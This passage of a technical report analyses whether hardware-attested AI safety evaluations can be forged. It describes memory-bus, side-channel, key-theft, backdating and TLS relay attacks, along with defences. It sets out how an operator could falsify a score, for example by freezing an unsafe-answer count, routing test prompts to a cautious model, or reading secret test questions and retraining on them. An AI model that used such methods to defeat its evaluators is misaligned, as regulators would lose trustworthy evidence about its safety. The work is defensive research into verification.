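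The researchers recorded 100 traces for each of 20 language models and trained classifiers to tell the models apart. The best classifier was right about 94 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for guessing. The same method identified 25 CPU benchmarks with up to 89 per cent accuracy, even though the victim was not using the GPU.

Accuracy fell to 72 per cent when the researchers trained a classifier on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's. This figure is more realistic for an attacker who cannot collect training data on the victim's machine, though still far better than chance.

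They also estimated how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They tested only one small model, Gemma 3 1B, with 20 prompts and one request at a time. Token counts would be harder to estimate on a busy service that handles many requests together.

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider the leak a security issue. It said that the leak is coarse and that customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink. The second argument does not rule out the attack, because the spy times the driver and does not need to share a physical link with the victim. The first is more reasonable, because the demonstrated attacks reveal which model is running and roughly how much text it handles, but not the text itself.

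### Leaks through the server's main memory

Two GPUs with no direct connection can share the CPU's main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this memory to spy on one GPU from another. The spy and victim ran as separate processes, containers or user accounts, not in confidential VMs.

The spy repeatedly reads its own data from main memory and times the reads. When the victim's GPU writes to many different pages of main memory, the two compete for the memory controller and the spy's reads slow down. The delay was about 80 nanoseconds in a controlled test. Writing the same amount of data to a small area produced no such delay, which suggests that looking up many page addresses causes the slowdown.

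The attack targeted language models that were too large for the GPU or configured to keep part of their data in main memory. The time a model spends generating an answer roughly indicates the answer's length. When the spy could tell where each request began and ended, its estimates ranked the answers by length almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. It separated the requests in six of nine tests on the three larger models.

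In some cases the spy could tell whether a model had refused a request, because refusals tend to be shorter than answers. The best result was a balanced accuracy of 95.5 per cent (guessing gives 50), on a very small model and 44 prompts. The method did not work on Mistral-7B, which rarely refused forbidden requests and answered most of them at full length. An operator who could count refusals during a secret safety evaluation would know how the test was going and could stop it if the results were bad.

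However, two findings give good reason to doubt that this attack would work on an H100 in confidential mode. Song and colleagues found no signal when data passed through an intermediate buffer on its way to main memory, and confidential mode sends everything through staging buffers. They also found no leak from a widely used serving system, vLLM with LMCache, which writes to main memory only in short bursts. Researchers should repeat the experiment when trusted I/O becomes available, because it would remove the staging buffers.

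None of these three studies recovers a model's weights or the text of a conversation. In that respect they are weaker than HyperTheft, which used patterns in encrypted processor memory to build working copies of small models.

### Changing a GPU's memory with Rowhammer

Rowhammer attacks change data in memory without writing to it. The attacker accesses one row of memory cells so often that electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. On a GPU, a flipped bit could change one of a model's weights after a program has hashed the weights.

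Nazaraliyev and colleagues summarise five attacks on GPUs. GPUHammer, published in 2025, was the first. Its bit flips made machine learning models less accurate. GPUBreach and GeForge corrupted the GPU's page tables to gain higher privileges, while GDDRHammer used the GPU to attack other parts of the computer. GPUThor caused usable bit flips on GPUs with error-correcting memory, which is supposed to repair them.

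The summary does not describe any of these as an attack on confidential mode. GPUHammer also targeted GDDR, the type of memory used on graphics cards. The H100 instead uses high-bandwidth memory inside the chip's package, so GPUHammer's success does not show that the H100's memory is vulnerable.

An attacker using Rowhammer against a GPU in confidential mode would first need a way to run code on it. The VM controls the GPU, and the firewall keeps the host out of the GPU's protected memory. Gu and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on GPU hardware usually assume the attacker and victim share direct access to the GPU, so those attacks become most dangerous once someone has broken into the VM. A developer who supplies closed code to run its model inside the VM may already have that access.

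### The GPU's attestation key

Gu and colleagues did not extract a GPU's identity key or attestation key, and the three leakage studies do not attack attestation. Someone who obtained either key could forge GPU reports until NVIDIA discovered the theft and revoked the certificate. The software in a genuine VM would detect the revocation during its online check.

TEE.fail makes this theft less necessary, because an operator can buy an H100, get genuine GPU reports from it and forge only the Intel half of the evidence.

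## What do these attacks do to an attested safety result?

In the evaluation example, a published program inside a confidential VM tests a model and produces an attestation report that binds the score to hashes of the weights, the evaluation code and the test set. The regulator accepts the score because it believes that a genuine TEE ran the program and that nobody interfered with the run.

A stolen attestation key or a forged measurement lets an attacker mislead the regulator about which program ran, or whether any program ran at all. Write access to the TEE's memory lets an attacker interfere with the computation even when the right program is running. Read access only exposes secrets.

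| Capability | What the attacker can do to the evaluation | Can the regulator still believe this score? | Damage beyond this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen attestation key | Sign any score for any model | No | Every report signed with the key becomes doubtful |
| Forged measurement | Run altered evaluation code and pass it off as the agreed code | No | Other reports from the same server become doubtful |
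| Write access | Change the weights or the score during the run | No | Other reports from the same server become doubtful |
| Read access | Copy the weights or the secret test questions | Yes | The test is spoilt for later models, and the developer may lose its weights |

### How each capability affects the score

Someone with a stolen key can forge a safety result without running the test or even owning a model. They can sign a report containing the published program's measurement, the hashes the regulator expects and any score they like. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the TEE.fail researchers signed a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level. A regulator would reject that report after comparing its measurements with the expected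 ones, but a forger could avoid this by copying the expected measurement, which is public.

Keeping the test secret does not stop someone who can forge attestation reports. In the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, the evaluator encrypts the questions for a machine whose attestation report passes verification. If that report is forged, the evaluator sends the questions to an ordinary computer, where the forger can read them and compute the correct hash.

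An attacker who can forge a measurement can run an altered evaluation program on a real server. The program might discard half of the unsafe answers before it calculates the score, while the attestation still contains the hash of the agreed evaluation code.

An attacker with write access can falsify the agreed program's result, for example by restoring an old count of unsafe answers. If a model answers 40 of 500 prompts unsafely and the attacker freezes the count at 3, the reported unsafe rate falls from 8 per cent to 0.6 per cent. The measurement, the nonce and all three hashes are still correct, so the regulator has no grounds to reject the result. This attack does not need access to the GPU's own memory, which researchers have not yet broken into in confidential mode.

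Swapping the weights takes more work, because the attacker has to replace gigabytes of data with other meaningful data after the program has hashed it. A careless design could make this easier. In the post *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) warns that if a program hashes a model too early in the loading process, the hash may not identify the model that eventually runs.

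An attacker may be able to distort a safety result without changing the weights or the code. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) points out that attestation covers a TEE's starting configuration and the data its program adds, so changes in behaviour during the run go undetected. One of the paper's examples is a system that chooses among several models for each prompt. An attacker who manipulates that choice could send the test prompts to the most cautious model, and every model's hash would still be correct.

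An attack that only lets a developer read the test questions does not change the current score, but the developer can train its next model on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, notes that showing a developer the tests makes it easier to pass them while still breaking the rule they are meant to enforce. The developer may even be able to do this with the current model. It could read the questions during a first run, stop the virtual machine before it produces a report, train the model on the questions and start again. The second run would then produce an accurate report of the score, but for a model that had been trained on the test questions.

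An attacker who can read the right part of memory can also extract a signing key, and can then forge scores.

### What the chip makers leave to the data centre

Many of these attacks need physical access to the server, and AMD and Intel both decline to defend against physical attacks. AMD announced on 28 October 2025 that it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel wrote that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". In that earlier statement, about WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel advised parties that rely on attestation to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting".

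The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to this in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He describes TEEs as a way for one company to run a chip while another secures it and the customer controls the data. One of his readers, Rob Stubbs, answered that a processor can hardly protect a whole machine against every physical threat. That would take the anti-tamper mechanisms found in hardware security modules, dedicated devices for guarding keys.

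SEV-SNP and TDX meet their specifications, and AMD had excluded attacks on a running memory bus from its threat model as early as 2020. Both products may still be unsuitable for an attested evaluation, depending largely on who controls the building where the hardware runs.

### A customer who rents from a large cloud

A small developer might evaluate its model in a confidential VM rented from a large cloud company. The developer has a motive to cheat but cannot open the server, and the cloud company, which can, normally gains nothing from the developer's score.

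*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the security an outsider would face at a Google data centre, including armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. The attacker would have to get an interposer past all of this, fit it to a live server and retrieve the recordings, and several people would probably know about it. The author estimates that the attack itself takes 15 minutes, so only the data centre's security protects the keys. He still considers that security reasonable to rely on against most attackers.

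The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on making Google's firmware more transparent until she left in 2025. Glaze says the purpose of confidential computing is to make it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data, and she calls it a mistake to use it to avoid having to trust the host. She adds that a cloud company has no business reason to order thefts from its customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy the company. The same argument applies to a cloud company forging a score for a customer.

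The chip makers' position therefore holds up fairly well for rented servers, with some exceptions. A government can use the law instead of an interposer. In 2023, according to the essay, the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. Legal compulsion threatens secrets more than test scores, since a government may well want a copy of a model's weights but has less reason to falsify a score.

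A cloud company may also have a stake in the safety result. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud. A cloud company that has invested in a developer, or that sells access to the developer's models, would have a similar but weaker conflict of interest.

The relying party also has to know that the server is in the cloud, which an attestation report may not show. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential VMs, but the essay's author found no signed statement from Google that ties a TDX or SEV-SNP report to its data centres. He writes that he could run the same firmware in his basement and get a TDX report that looks exactly like one from Google's cloud. A developer could therefore present its own server as a rented one.

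### A developer that tests its model on its own servers

A large developer may prefer to run the evaluation in its own data centre, for instance to keep the weights on site. Guards and locked cages keep strangers out, but the developer controls them, so it has both physical access to the hardware and a motive to attack it.

In his paper on attested audits, Imamura formally treats every operator as untrusted, so the design's guarantees should hold whoever hosts the TEE. He concedes that TEE.fail strains this assumption in practice and that a developer hosting its own TEE could forge certificates. He wants a neutral party to run the machine instead.

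On a self-hosted server, the developer provides the physical protection. Intel advises studying a platform's physical protection, and Chuang and colleagues advise TEE users to make sure they trust their cloud. Neither piece of advice helps a regulator in this case, because a regulator that already trusted the developer would have little need for an attestation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes independence a core principle, meaning that auditors should be genuine third parties with carefully managed conflicts of interest. A self-hosted evaluation could nominally meet that standard if an independent institute wrote the test, chose the pass mark and checked the report, even though the company under test owns the machine that signs the score.

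*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., June 2025), published before WireTap and TEE.fail, states that isolation and full memory encryption deny physical attackers access to the data in use. This is no longer true of SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP. The paper also lists as an advantage that attested audits could shift costs from regulators to developers, who may be best placed to pay for the TEEs. Developers can pay for the hardware without hosting it, but a law that only required them to provide a TEE would let them host it and so have physical access to it.

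Attestation still has some value on a self-hosted server. Schnabl and colleagues point out that it prevents honest mistakes, such as mixing up two audit results or deploying the wrong version of a model. It also makes cheating a more serious act, because an employee can't just type a better number into a document and later call it an error. Someone would have to deliberately attack a server, and an interposer would be hard to explain as an accident.

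### A state that verifies another state

Suppose a treaty obliges its members to test powerful AI models before deploying them widely. Baker and colleagues give the example of a test that measures how far a model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. The state under inspection controls the data centres, can order its companies to cooperate and can spend far more than any company on finding new attacks. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, observes that an attacker could also practise in secret on a replica and use only the reliable methods on the real system.

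The chip makers' position fails in this case because it would make the state under suspicion responsible for securing the evidence. Gloria Z calls extracting keys over the memory bus "relatively low-hanging fruit in an international treaty scenario".

The inspecting state may distrust the chips as well. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, and anyone who can certify keys in their name can produce valid reports for chips that do not exist. Gloria Z thinks states would probably not accept a system that depends only on vendors from one country. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that the US government could compel a chip maker to disclose its chips' keys, although its author calls this speculative. A Chinese inspector would have to take the possibility seriously, even if nobody had opened a server to attack it.

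A state also needs to know what the other state's remaining computers are doing. An attestation report covers one virtual machine, and the operator can start another one next to it. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, whose operator hides 1 per cent of them. Those 100 GPUs would perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 100 days, even if every attestation report from the other 9,900 were genuine.

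### Whether the attacks rule the technology out

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that verification through features built into AI chips faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges", and they expected existing confidential computing to be hackable. They cited Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. They also worried that manufacturers usually cannot repair flaws in hardware they have already sold, and calculated that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Their analysis also covers the processors that work alongside AI chips, where the bus attacks later succeeded.

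Gloria Z agrees that current TEEs are too vulnerable to use in a treaty, but she thinks the problems are fixable and sees no fundamental limitation. Companies already sell private AI services that run on TEEs, so they have a commercial reason to improve them, and years of testing by friendly attackers could build confidence. But she admits that a company gains little from making its product robust against extreme adversaries. This weakens her argument considerably, because hostile states and dishonest operators are the adversaries that matter for verification.

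*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that researchers should give up on advanced chips that two rival states could both trust. Its main evidence is that specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would accept, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft instead proposes that each side check the other with devices it trusts itself, under physical surveillance. It is a first attempt that invites corrections, but the history it cites is a good reason for caution about mutually trusted chips.

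Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that requiring tamper-proof hardware is too strict, and that tamper-evident hardware, where interference leaves signs an inspector can find, would be enough. The paper compares this with how the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies nuclear materials. Current servers do not meet even this lower standard, because an operator can remove an interposer after obtaining the key, and neither the server's attestation status nor its signed reports will show that the device was there.

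For a regulator that has to decide now, the pessimists have the better case. Better chips may well be possible, but they would not make a report signed by a current chip any more trustworthy.

### How much a possible forgery lowers confidence

A simple calculation shows how the risk of forgery affects what a regulator should believe. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Imagine that a model has a prior probability of 0.5 of passing an honest test. A developer whose model passes always submits an attested result. A developer whose model fails submits one only if it can forge it and does, which happens with probability *f*. The probability that a model with an attested pass really passed is then

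P(passed | attested) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*f*)

Suppose 100 developers have models that pass and 100 have models that fail, and a fraction *f* of the failing developers forge a pass. If *f* is 0.01, the regulator receives 101 attested passes, of which 100 are true, so it can be 99 per cent confident in each. If *f* is 0.3, it receives 130 attested passes, of which 30 are false, and its confidence drops to 77 per cent.

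The prior probability matters too. If it is *p* instead of 0.5, the formula becomes *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Prior probability of passing | *f* = 0.01 | *f* = 0.1 | *f* = 0.3 | *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.1 |

In the last column, every developer with a failing model forges a pass, so the report doesn't change the regulator's confidence. The bottom row, where the regulator has good reason to expect the model to fail, is the most worrying. An attested pass with *f* at 0.3 leaves the regulator only 27 per cent confident, in the situation where it most needs the evidence and the developer has most to gain from forging it.

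The calculation favors attestation in one respect, because it omits developers who run an honest test repeatedly and submit only the best score. Including them would add more undeserved passes.

### What makes forgery more or less likely

*f* is the probability that a developer is able to forge a result times the probability that it would do so if able. Renting from a neutral cloud lowers the first probability. We can assume that a large developer is able to forge results on its own servers, so there *f* is roughly the probability that it is willing to cheat. The regulator then has to judge whether the developer is honest, which attestation was meant to make unnecessary.

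Equipment costs do little to keep *f* low, because the price of an interposer is negligible for any developer of large AI models. Skilled labour is scarcer, but these developers employ many hardware engineers, and published designs reduce the skill required. Each publication also raises *f* simultaneously for every developer that hosts its own servers.

The number of people involved may be a better safeguard. Baker and colleagues write that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Forging a score requires attacking the server and writing the false report, and one person could do both. But the engineers who trained the model may know that it does badly on such tests, and they could be surprised to read that it passed.

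*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses a rule about penalties from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A cheater who wants to stay hidden is deterred when the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the expected gain. As an invented example, suppose a forged pass lets a developer release a model three months earlier and earn an extra $100 million. The penalty would have to exceed $2 billion if the chance of detection were 5 per cent, or $200 million if it were 50 per cent. A fine about the size of the gain would not deter a developer who expected not to be caught.

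Detection is difficult because a forged report passes all the cryptographic checks. The draft's rule works best in a system with many layers of monitoring, where an attacker has to get past every layer on every attempt and a single failure exposes them. An evaluation that relies on attestation alone has only one layer. On some servers the attacker can fail several times without anyone noticing, as the repeated attempts on the debug bit in Fabricked and DDRop show.

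The model's behaviour may still reveal the forgery. If a model supposedly refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests and users find that it answers many of them, the regulator will ask questions. But the mismatch does not show whether somebody cheated or something went wrong, which the draft calls the attribution problem. Scores in *Attestable Audits* varied by four points between runs of the same model, so a regulator that repeated an evaluation and got a score four points lower could not conclude that the original was false. Only a large discrepancy would count as evidence of forgery, so a careful forger would improve a score just enough to pass.

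### Reports that look older than they are

An attestation report doesn't prove when the chip signed it, so someone who steals a key can sign a report today and claim it is a year old.

A nonce shows that a report was signed after the regulator chose the nonce, but not how long after. A developer that received a nonce in March and extracted its server's key in October could sign a report with the March nonce and present it as a result from March. Imamura's certificates contain no nonce, so they do not establish even an earliest signing date.

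The regulator that sent the nonce would notice that the answer arrived seven months late, but a court or business partner that first sees the report in October would not. Schnabl and colleagues propose that, after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use such a report to prove in court that the model driving the car had passed its audit. But the accident also gives the operator a new reason to forge an audit. If it still has the server, it could then extract the key and sign a report that appears to come from the week before the accident.

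The paper's design publishes every report in a public log, which would expose the forgery if the log reliably recorded when each entry arrived. The paper describes protocols without replay protection or regular key replacement, though it calls both important for real use.

Checking the patch level does not expose a backdated report either. On AMD's chips, an attacker who obtains the current firmware's secret in October can also calculate the key the chip used in March and use it to sign a report showing the patch level that was normal in March.

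Stolen keys also make it easier for a developer to disown a genuine report. If the report shows that a model failed a dangerous-capability test, the developer can cite the published attacks and claim that someone forged the report. Revoking the key would not resolve the dispute, because it would give people the same reason to doubt the genuine reports signed with that key.

### Flaws that come to light after a decision

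A regulator may have accepted a result when it estimated *f* at 0.01 and was 99 per cent confident in the result. If it later learns of a cheap attack that would already have worked on the same server, it might raise *f* to 0.3. Its confidence would then fall to 77 per cent, although nothing about the model or the test has changed.

How much to raise *f* depends on who could have known about the attack when the score was produced. TEE.fail became public in October 2025, but it works on servers sold well before then, and the researchers used outdated instruments that anyone could have bought earlier. A score that a developer produced on its own TDX server in 2024 is therefore open to doubt, though it deserves somewhat more trust than one from 2026, when any hardware engineer could read how the attack works.

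Gloria Z describes verification as an ongoing process in which new information can invalidate earlier results. She recommends treating machines with old firmware as insecure as soon as a fix is available. This works for flaws that the chip maker repairs, but attacks on the memory bus have no fix that would separate safe servers from unsafe ones. A regulator therefore has to look at who had physical access to each machine. Results from a well-guarded neutral data centre may remain valid even when those from a developer's own servers do not.

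Repeating the evaluation on better hardware would settle many doubtful cases, but this may not be possible if the developer has deleted the weights or the secret questions have leaked. The decision may also be irreversible. If a regulator lets a developer publish a model's weights because of an attested pass, nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Before allowing this, the regulator should ask whether it would still agree if the server turned out to be compromised, since its confidence could then fall back to what it was before the report.

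## What would make such a result harder to forge?

Better memory encryption would stop most attacks on the memory bus, but current servers don't have it. For now, a regulator gains more from controlling where the evaluation runs and checking the score by a second method.

### Restoring freshness

Early SGX used a counter tree to prevent replay, but only for a small amount of memory. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues proposed SecDDR, a design with lower overhead that protects the path between the processor and the memory module.

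SecDDR encrypts the authentication code that accompanies each line of data on the bus, using a counter that the processor and the memory module both advance at every transfer. If an interposer records a line and its encrypted code at transfer 10 and replays them at transfer 50, the processor decrypts the code with counter value 50, gets the wrong result and detects the replay.

An attacker might instead keep a write from reaching its address, leaving old data in place. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues anticipated this attack before DDRop demonstrated it. In their design, the module checks an encrypted checksum of each write before storing it, which exposes a changed address. If an interposer made the module discard the whole command, as DDRop does, the two counters should no longer match and later reads should fail.

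SecDDR does not change how the processor encrypts the data itself, so TEE.fail would still work against deterministic encryption. SecDDR also supports counter-based encryption, which hides repeated values. With that encryption, SecDDR slowed the system by at most 3 per cent, although the encryption is itself slower than AES-XTS. SecDDR remains a research proposal, and the main obstacle to adopting it is that memory makers would have to add security logic to their chips.

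### Integrity codes and start-up checks

TDX's cryptographic integrity mode, which detects altered ciphertext, is available now. Intel (2026) says the mode needs no extra memory bandwidth because its integrity codes travel in the error-correction bits. This leaves less room for error correction, so the server becomes less reliable.

De Meulemeester and colleagues found that the mode does not stop an operator from forging the measurement of its own virtual machine, and a developer needs only that forgery to fake a score. The mode does not stop the TEE.fail attack either.

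Before turning on TDX, Intel's firmware locks the memory settings and checks for aliases, which stops BadRAM but not Battering RAM. Firmware could repeat the check at random moments and catch any alias active at the time. The repeated checks would still not detect TEE.fail or DDRop, because neither creates aliases.

### Packages that detect tampering

In November 2026, AMD announced Versal TR, a family of chips with built-in tamper detection. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, each has a second piece of silicon bonded to its back, with sensors across the whole surface. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an attacker could otherwise watch the transistors from behind or disturb them with a laser. The chip will not start if someone tampers with the protective layer or removes it.

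Versal TR chips are for defence systems, networking and industrial equipment, and are not server processors. Samples are due in the second half of 2027. AMD warns that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof".

The same layer on a server processor would not stop an interposer, because the memory modules sit outside the processor's package. The server's maker would have to enclose the processor and memory together, with sensors that erase the keys when someone opens the enclosure. According to TechRadar, AMD says customers who build their own protective enclosures face extra costs for specialist engineering and testing.

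### Moving the server to a neutral building

A regulator can also have a third party, such as a university computing centre, host the server. The developer would send encrypted weights. With the server hosted elsewhere, the developer could no longer fit an interposer or change the firmware. This needs no new technology and costs little beyond hosting and security.

However, the host now has physical access to a machine that holds someone else's weights, which may be worth far more than a test score. A dishonest host might use an interposer to switch on debug mode and copy the weights. A developer of a leading model may therefore refuse to send its weights or insist on posting its own guards. The two sides could instead share custody by keeping the server in a cage that opens only with both sides' keys.

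A numbered seal on the case can show whether someone has opened it. The seal has to stay on from the inspection until the end of the run, because an attacker can install a DDRop device in minutes. It also cannot undo an earlier theft of the attestation key.

The evaluator should supply the server, or at least have the server's keys replaced before sealing it. *TEE Anchor* mentions SGX Factory Reset, an Intel feature that clears platform information an attacker could later use to forge reports. After the keys are replaced, the regulator would accept only reports that carry the server's new identity.

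An on-site evaluator can inspect the memory modules, watch who approaches the server and record each restart. They cannot see malicious firmware, so they would miss an attack like Mior.

### Registers of known processors

A neutral building helps only if the regulator can tell that a report came from there. Each processor with TDX or SEV-SNP has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the accompanying certificates. The regulator can look up this identifier in a list of processors at known sites.

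Google now publishes such a register for its TDX servers. According to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, an entry gives the server's zone and the date when Google last issued its attestation certificates. Google also ties each report to one virtual machine by including a hash of the customer's project number, zone and virtual machine number. Flashbots, which runs services on TEEs, has added the register check to its software so that users can tell whether a report comes from a Google data centre.

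Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements would let any owner do something similar. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular processor belongs to a named owner. The owner, cloud company or fleet manager signs it, not Intel. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers.

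*TEE Anchor* applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Its check added about 5 milliseconds to the verification of a report.

These lists of processors make a stolen key much less useful. Intel's certificates tie each key to one processor, so a report forged with a key from the developer's own server carries that server's identifier. A regulator that accepts only reports from processors at a neutral site will reject it.

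The regulator still has to trust whoever signs the entries. A developer could sign a valid endorsement for a server in its own building. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that share a register, tries to prevent this by having members inspect machines in person or by using tamper-evident radio tags. *TEE Anchor* reports that new entries also need a majority vote and describes the process as costly.

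Entries can also become outdated. Endorsements from Intel's tool last five years by default, and Bronk and colleagues' format has no built-in way to revoke them. If a data centre sold a server after two years, the buyer could extract its key and, for three more years, sign reports that appeared to come from the data centre. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods, and *TEE Anchor* lets the organisation revoke its own certificates.

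A register shows who owns a server but not which hypervisor is running on it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of the software that starts the machine. The cloud company certifies the TPM. The confidential VM's report includes a hash of a signing key, and the key works only if the recorded software is the expected version. A verifier can then detect a modified hypervisor, or an operator who runs the VM at home and gets TPM signatures from a rented server.

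The researchers built a prototype on Google's TDX servers. *TEE Anchor* cites about half a second for a signature from a physical TPM. The security proof assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures, so it does not cover a stolen attestation key.

### Checking where the connection goes

An evaluator who sends secret questions over a network must also know that the questions reach the processor that signed the report. In 2026, researchers showed that a widely used way of checking this can fail.

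TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections, begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on a secret key. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to show that the other side is a TEE.

In a diversion attack, the attacker sends the client to a different TEE running the same program. For example, one copy might run in a guarded data centre and another in the attacker's office. Both copies have the same measurement, so it does not reveal the switch. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports such attacks in Intel's version of attested TLS and in a draft internet standard.

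In a relay attack, the attacker opens a connection to a genuine TEE and passes the TEE's report to the client. The client accepts the report and encrypts its data for the attacker. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) formally analyzed seven ways of binding a report to a connection during the handshake and found that none prevents relay attacks. Sardar (2026) traces the problem to binding the report to a server whose identity the client has not yet checked.

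The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* lists Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products.

Researchers disagree about how easy a relay attack is. In well-designed versions of attested TLS, the attacker needs a private key from the TEE or its platform. *TEE Anchor* argues that stealing this key requires a physical attack, so keeping the server in a guarded building would prevent the theft. Sardar and colleagues say physical access is unnecessary. They note that poor random numbers can make keys predictable, and that some AMD Zen 5 processors had a flaw of this kind. They do not claim that the flaw broke an attested TLS product.

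A regulator doesn't have to settle this disagreement, because a fix is available. Sardar and colleagues recommend performing attestation after the handshake and binding the report to the secret the two sides now share. In a relay attack, the client and the TEE have separate connections with different secrets, so the report would not match. One affected company, Privasys, made this change in September 2026. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead proposes attesting the key material the server creates for the current connection and checking the service's identity separately.

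An evaluator who relies on a claim about location has to check both the processor's identifier and the connection. Otherwise, the register may correctly place the processor in a Google data centre while the questions go to a machine elsewhere. The final score is less exposed to this problem because it is inside the signed report, so it doesn't matter how the report reaches the regulator.

### Repeating the evaluation

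A regulator could require the same evaluation on both Intel and AMD hardware. Suppose a developer with a failing model has a 0.3 chance of forging a pass on each machine. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that both succeed is 0.09. If the regulator is initially 50 per cent confident that the model is safe enough to pass, one attested pass raises that confidence to 77 per cent, and two raise it to 92 per cent.

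This calculation fails if the developer owns both machines. If 30 per cent of developers are willing to cheat and can attack either server, the same 30 per cent will forge both results. TEE.fail and DDRop affect both Intel and AMD, and both servers would probably use NVIDIA GPUs. A second vendor is most useful when a different neutral party hosts each server, though it still doubles the computing required.

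Repeating a random sample of questions takes less computation than repeating the whole test. Suppose a developer replaces 37 unsafe answers with safe ones in a 500-question test and publishes hashes of all its answers. The regulator then chooses 50 questions at random to repeat on an independent server. Each false answer has a one in ten chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes none of the 37 is about 0.9³⁷, or 2 per cent. If the developer had replaced only three answers, the chance would be about 0.9³, or 73 per cent.

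Honest runs can also give different answers. Computers round numbers during a calculation, so the order of operations can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A GPU may change the order depending on its software or on how many requests it processes together. A tiny difference can then change one word of an answer and everything after it.

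The second server can avoid this problem by processing the recorded answer instead of writing a new one. It calculates how likely the model was to choose each word, given the words before it. Small rounding differences are acceptable, but a word that the model would almost never have chosen suggests a forgery. The regulator should also fix the random numbers that the model uses to choose words. Otherwise, the developer could generate 20 answers to each question and submit the safest one.

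### Public logs

A public log can prevent backdating if every report must appear in it within a day. Anyone can read the log, and its operator cannot change old entries without leaving evidence. The developer can still forge a report and submit it on time.

A log could also expose abandoned runs. The evaluation program would record the start of each run and wait for a signed receipt before continuing, so the regulator could see any run without a result. An attacker who can forge attestation reports could bypass the program and its log entries. Similar logs already exist for website certificates, and Rezabek and colleagues suggest using one to detect attestation keys reused across machines.

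### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model gave a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that, like a hash, fixes the weights. The regulator then sends a question, and the developer returns an answer and a proof. The regulator checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer.

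Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. To check whether *A* × *B* = *C*, a computer can choose a random column of numbers *r* and compare *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*. If *C* is wrong, the results will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check about 50 million. Zero-knowledge systems combine similar methods with cryptography that hides the model's weights.

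These proofs do not depend on a secret inside a chip, so stealing an attestation key does not help a forger. If an interposer altered memory traffic and changed an answer, the developer could not produce a valid proof for it.

Creating the proof is much slower than running the model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving one pass through a 13-billion-weight model in less than 15 minutes. In 2025, the company Polyhedra reported that its zkPyTorch system took about 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. At that rate, proving 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take one machine about 174 days, although several machines could share the work. The enclave in *Attestable Audits*, which ran a model of similar size, would generate the same number of tokens in about 15 hours.

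The developer also has to see the questions to answer them and create the proofs, so the regulator cannot keep the test secret for later models. If the regulator sends the questions only after the developer has committed to the weights, the developer at least cannot train the current model on them.

The table compares the main measures.

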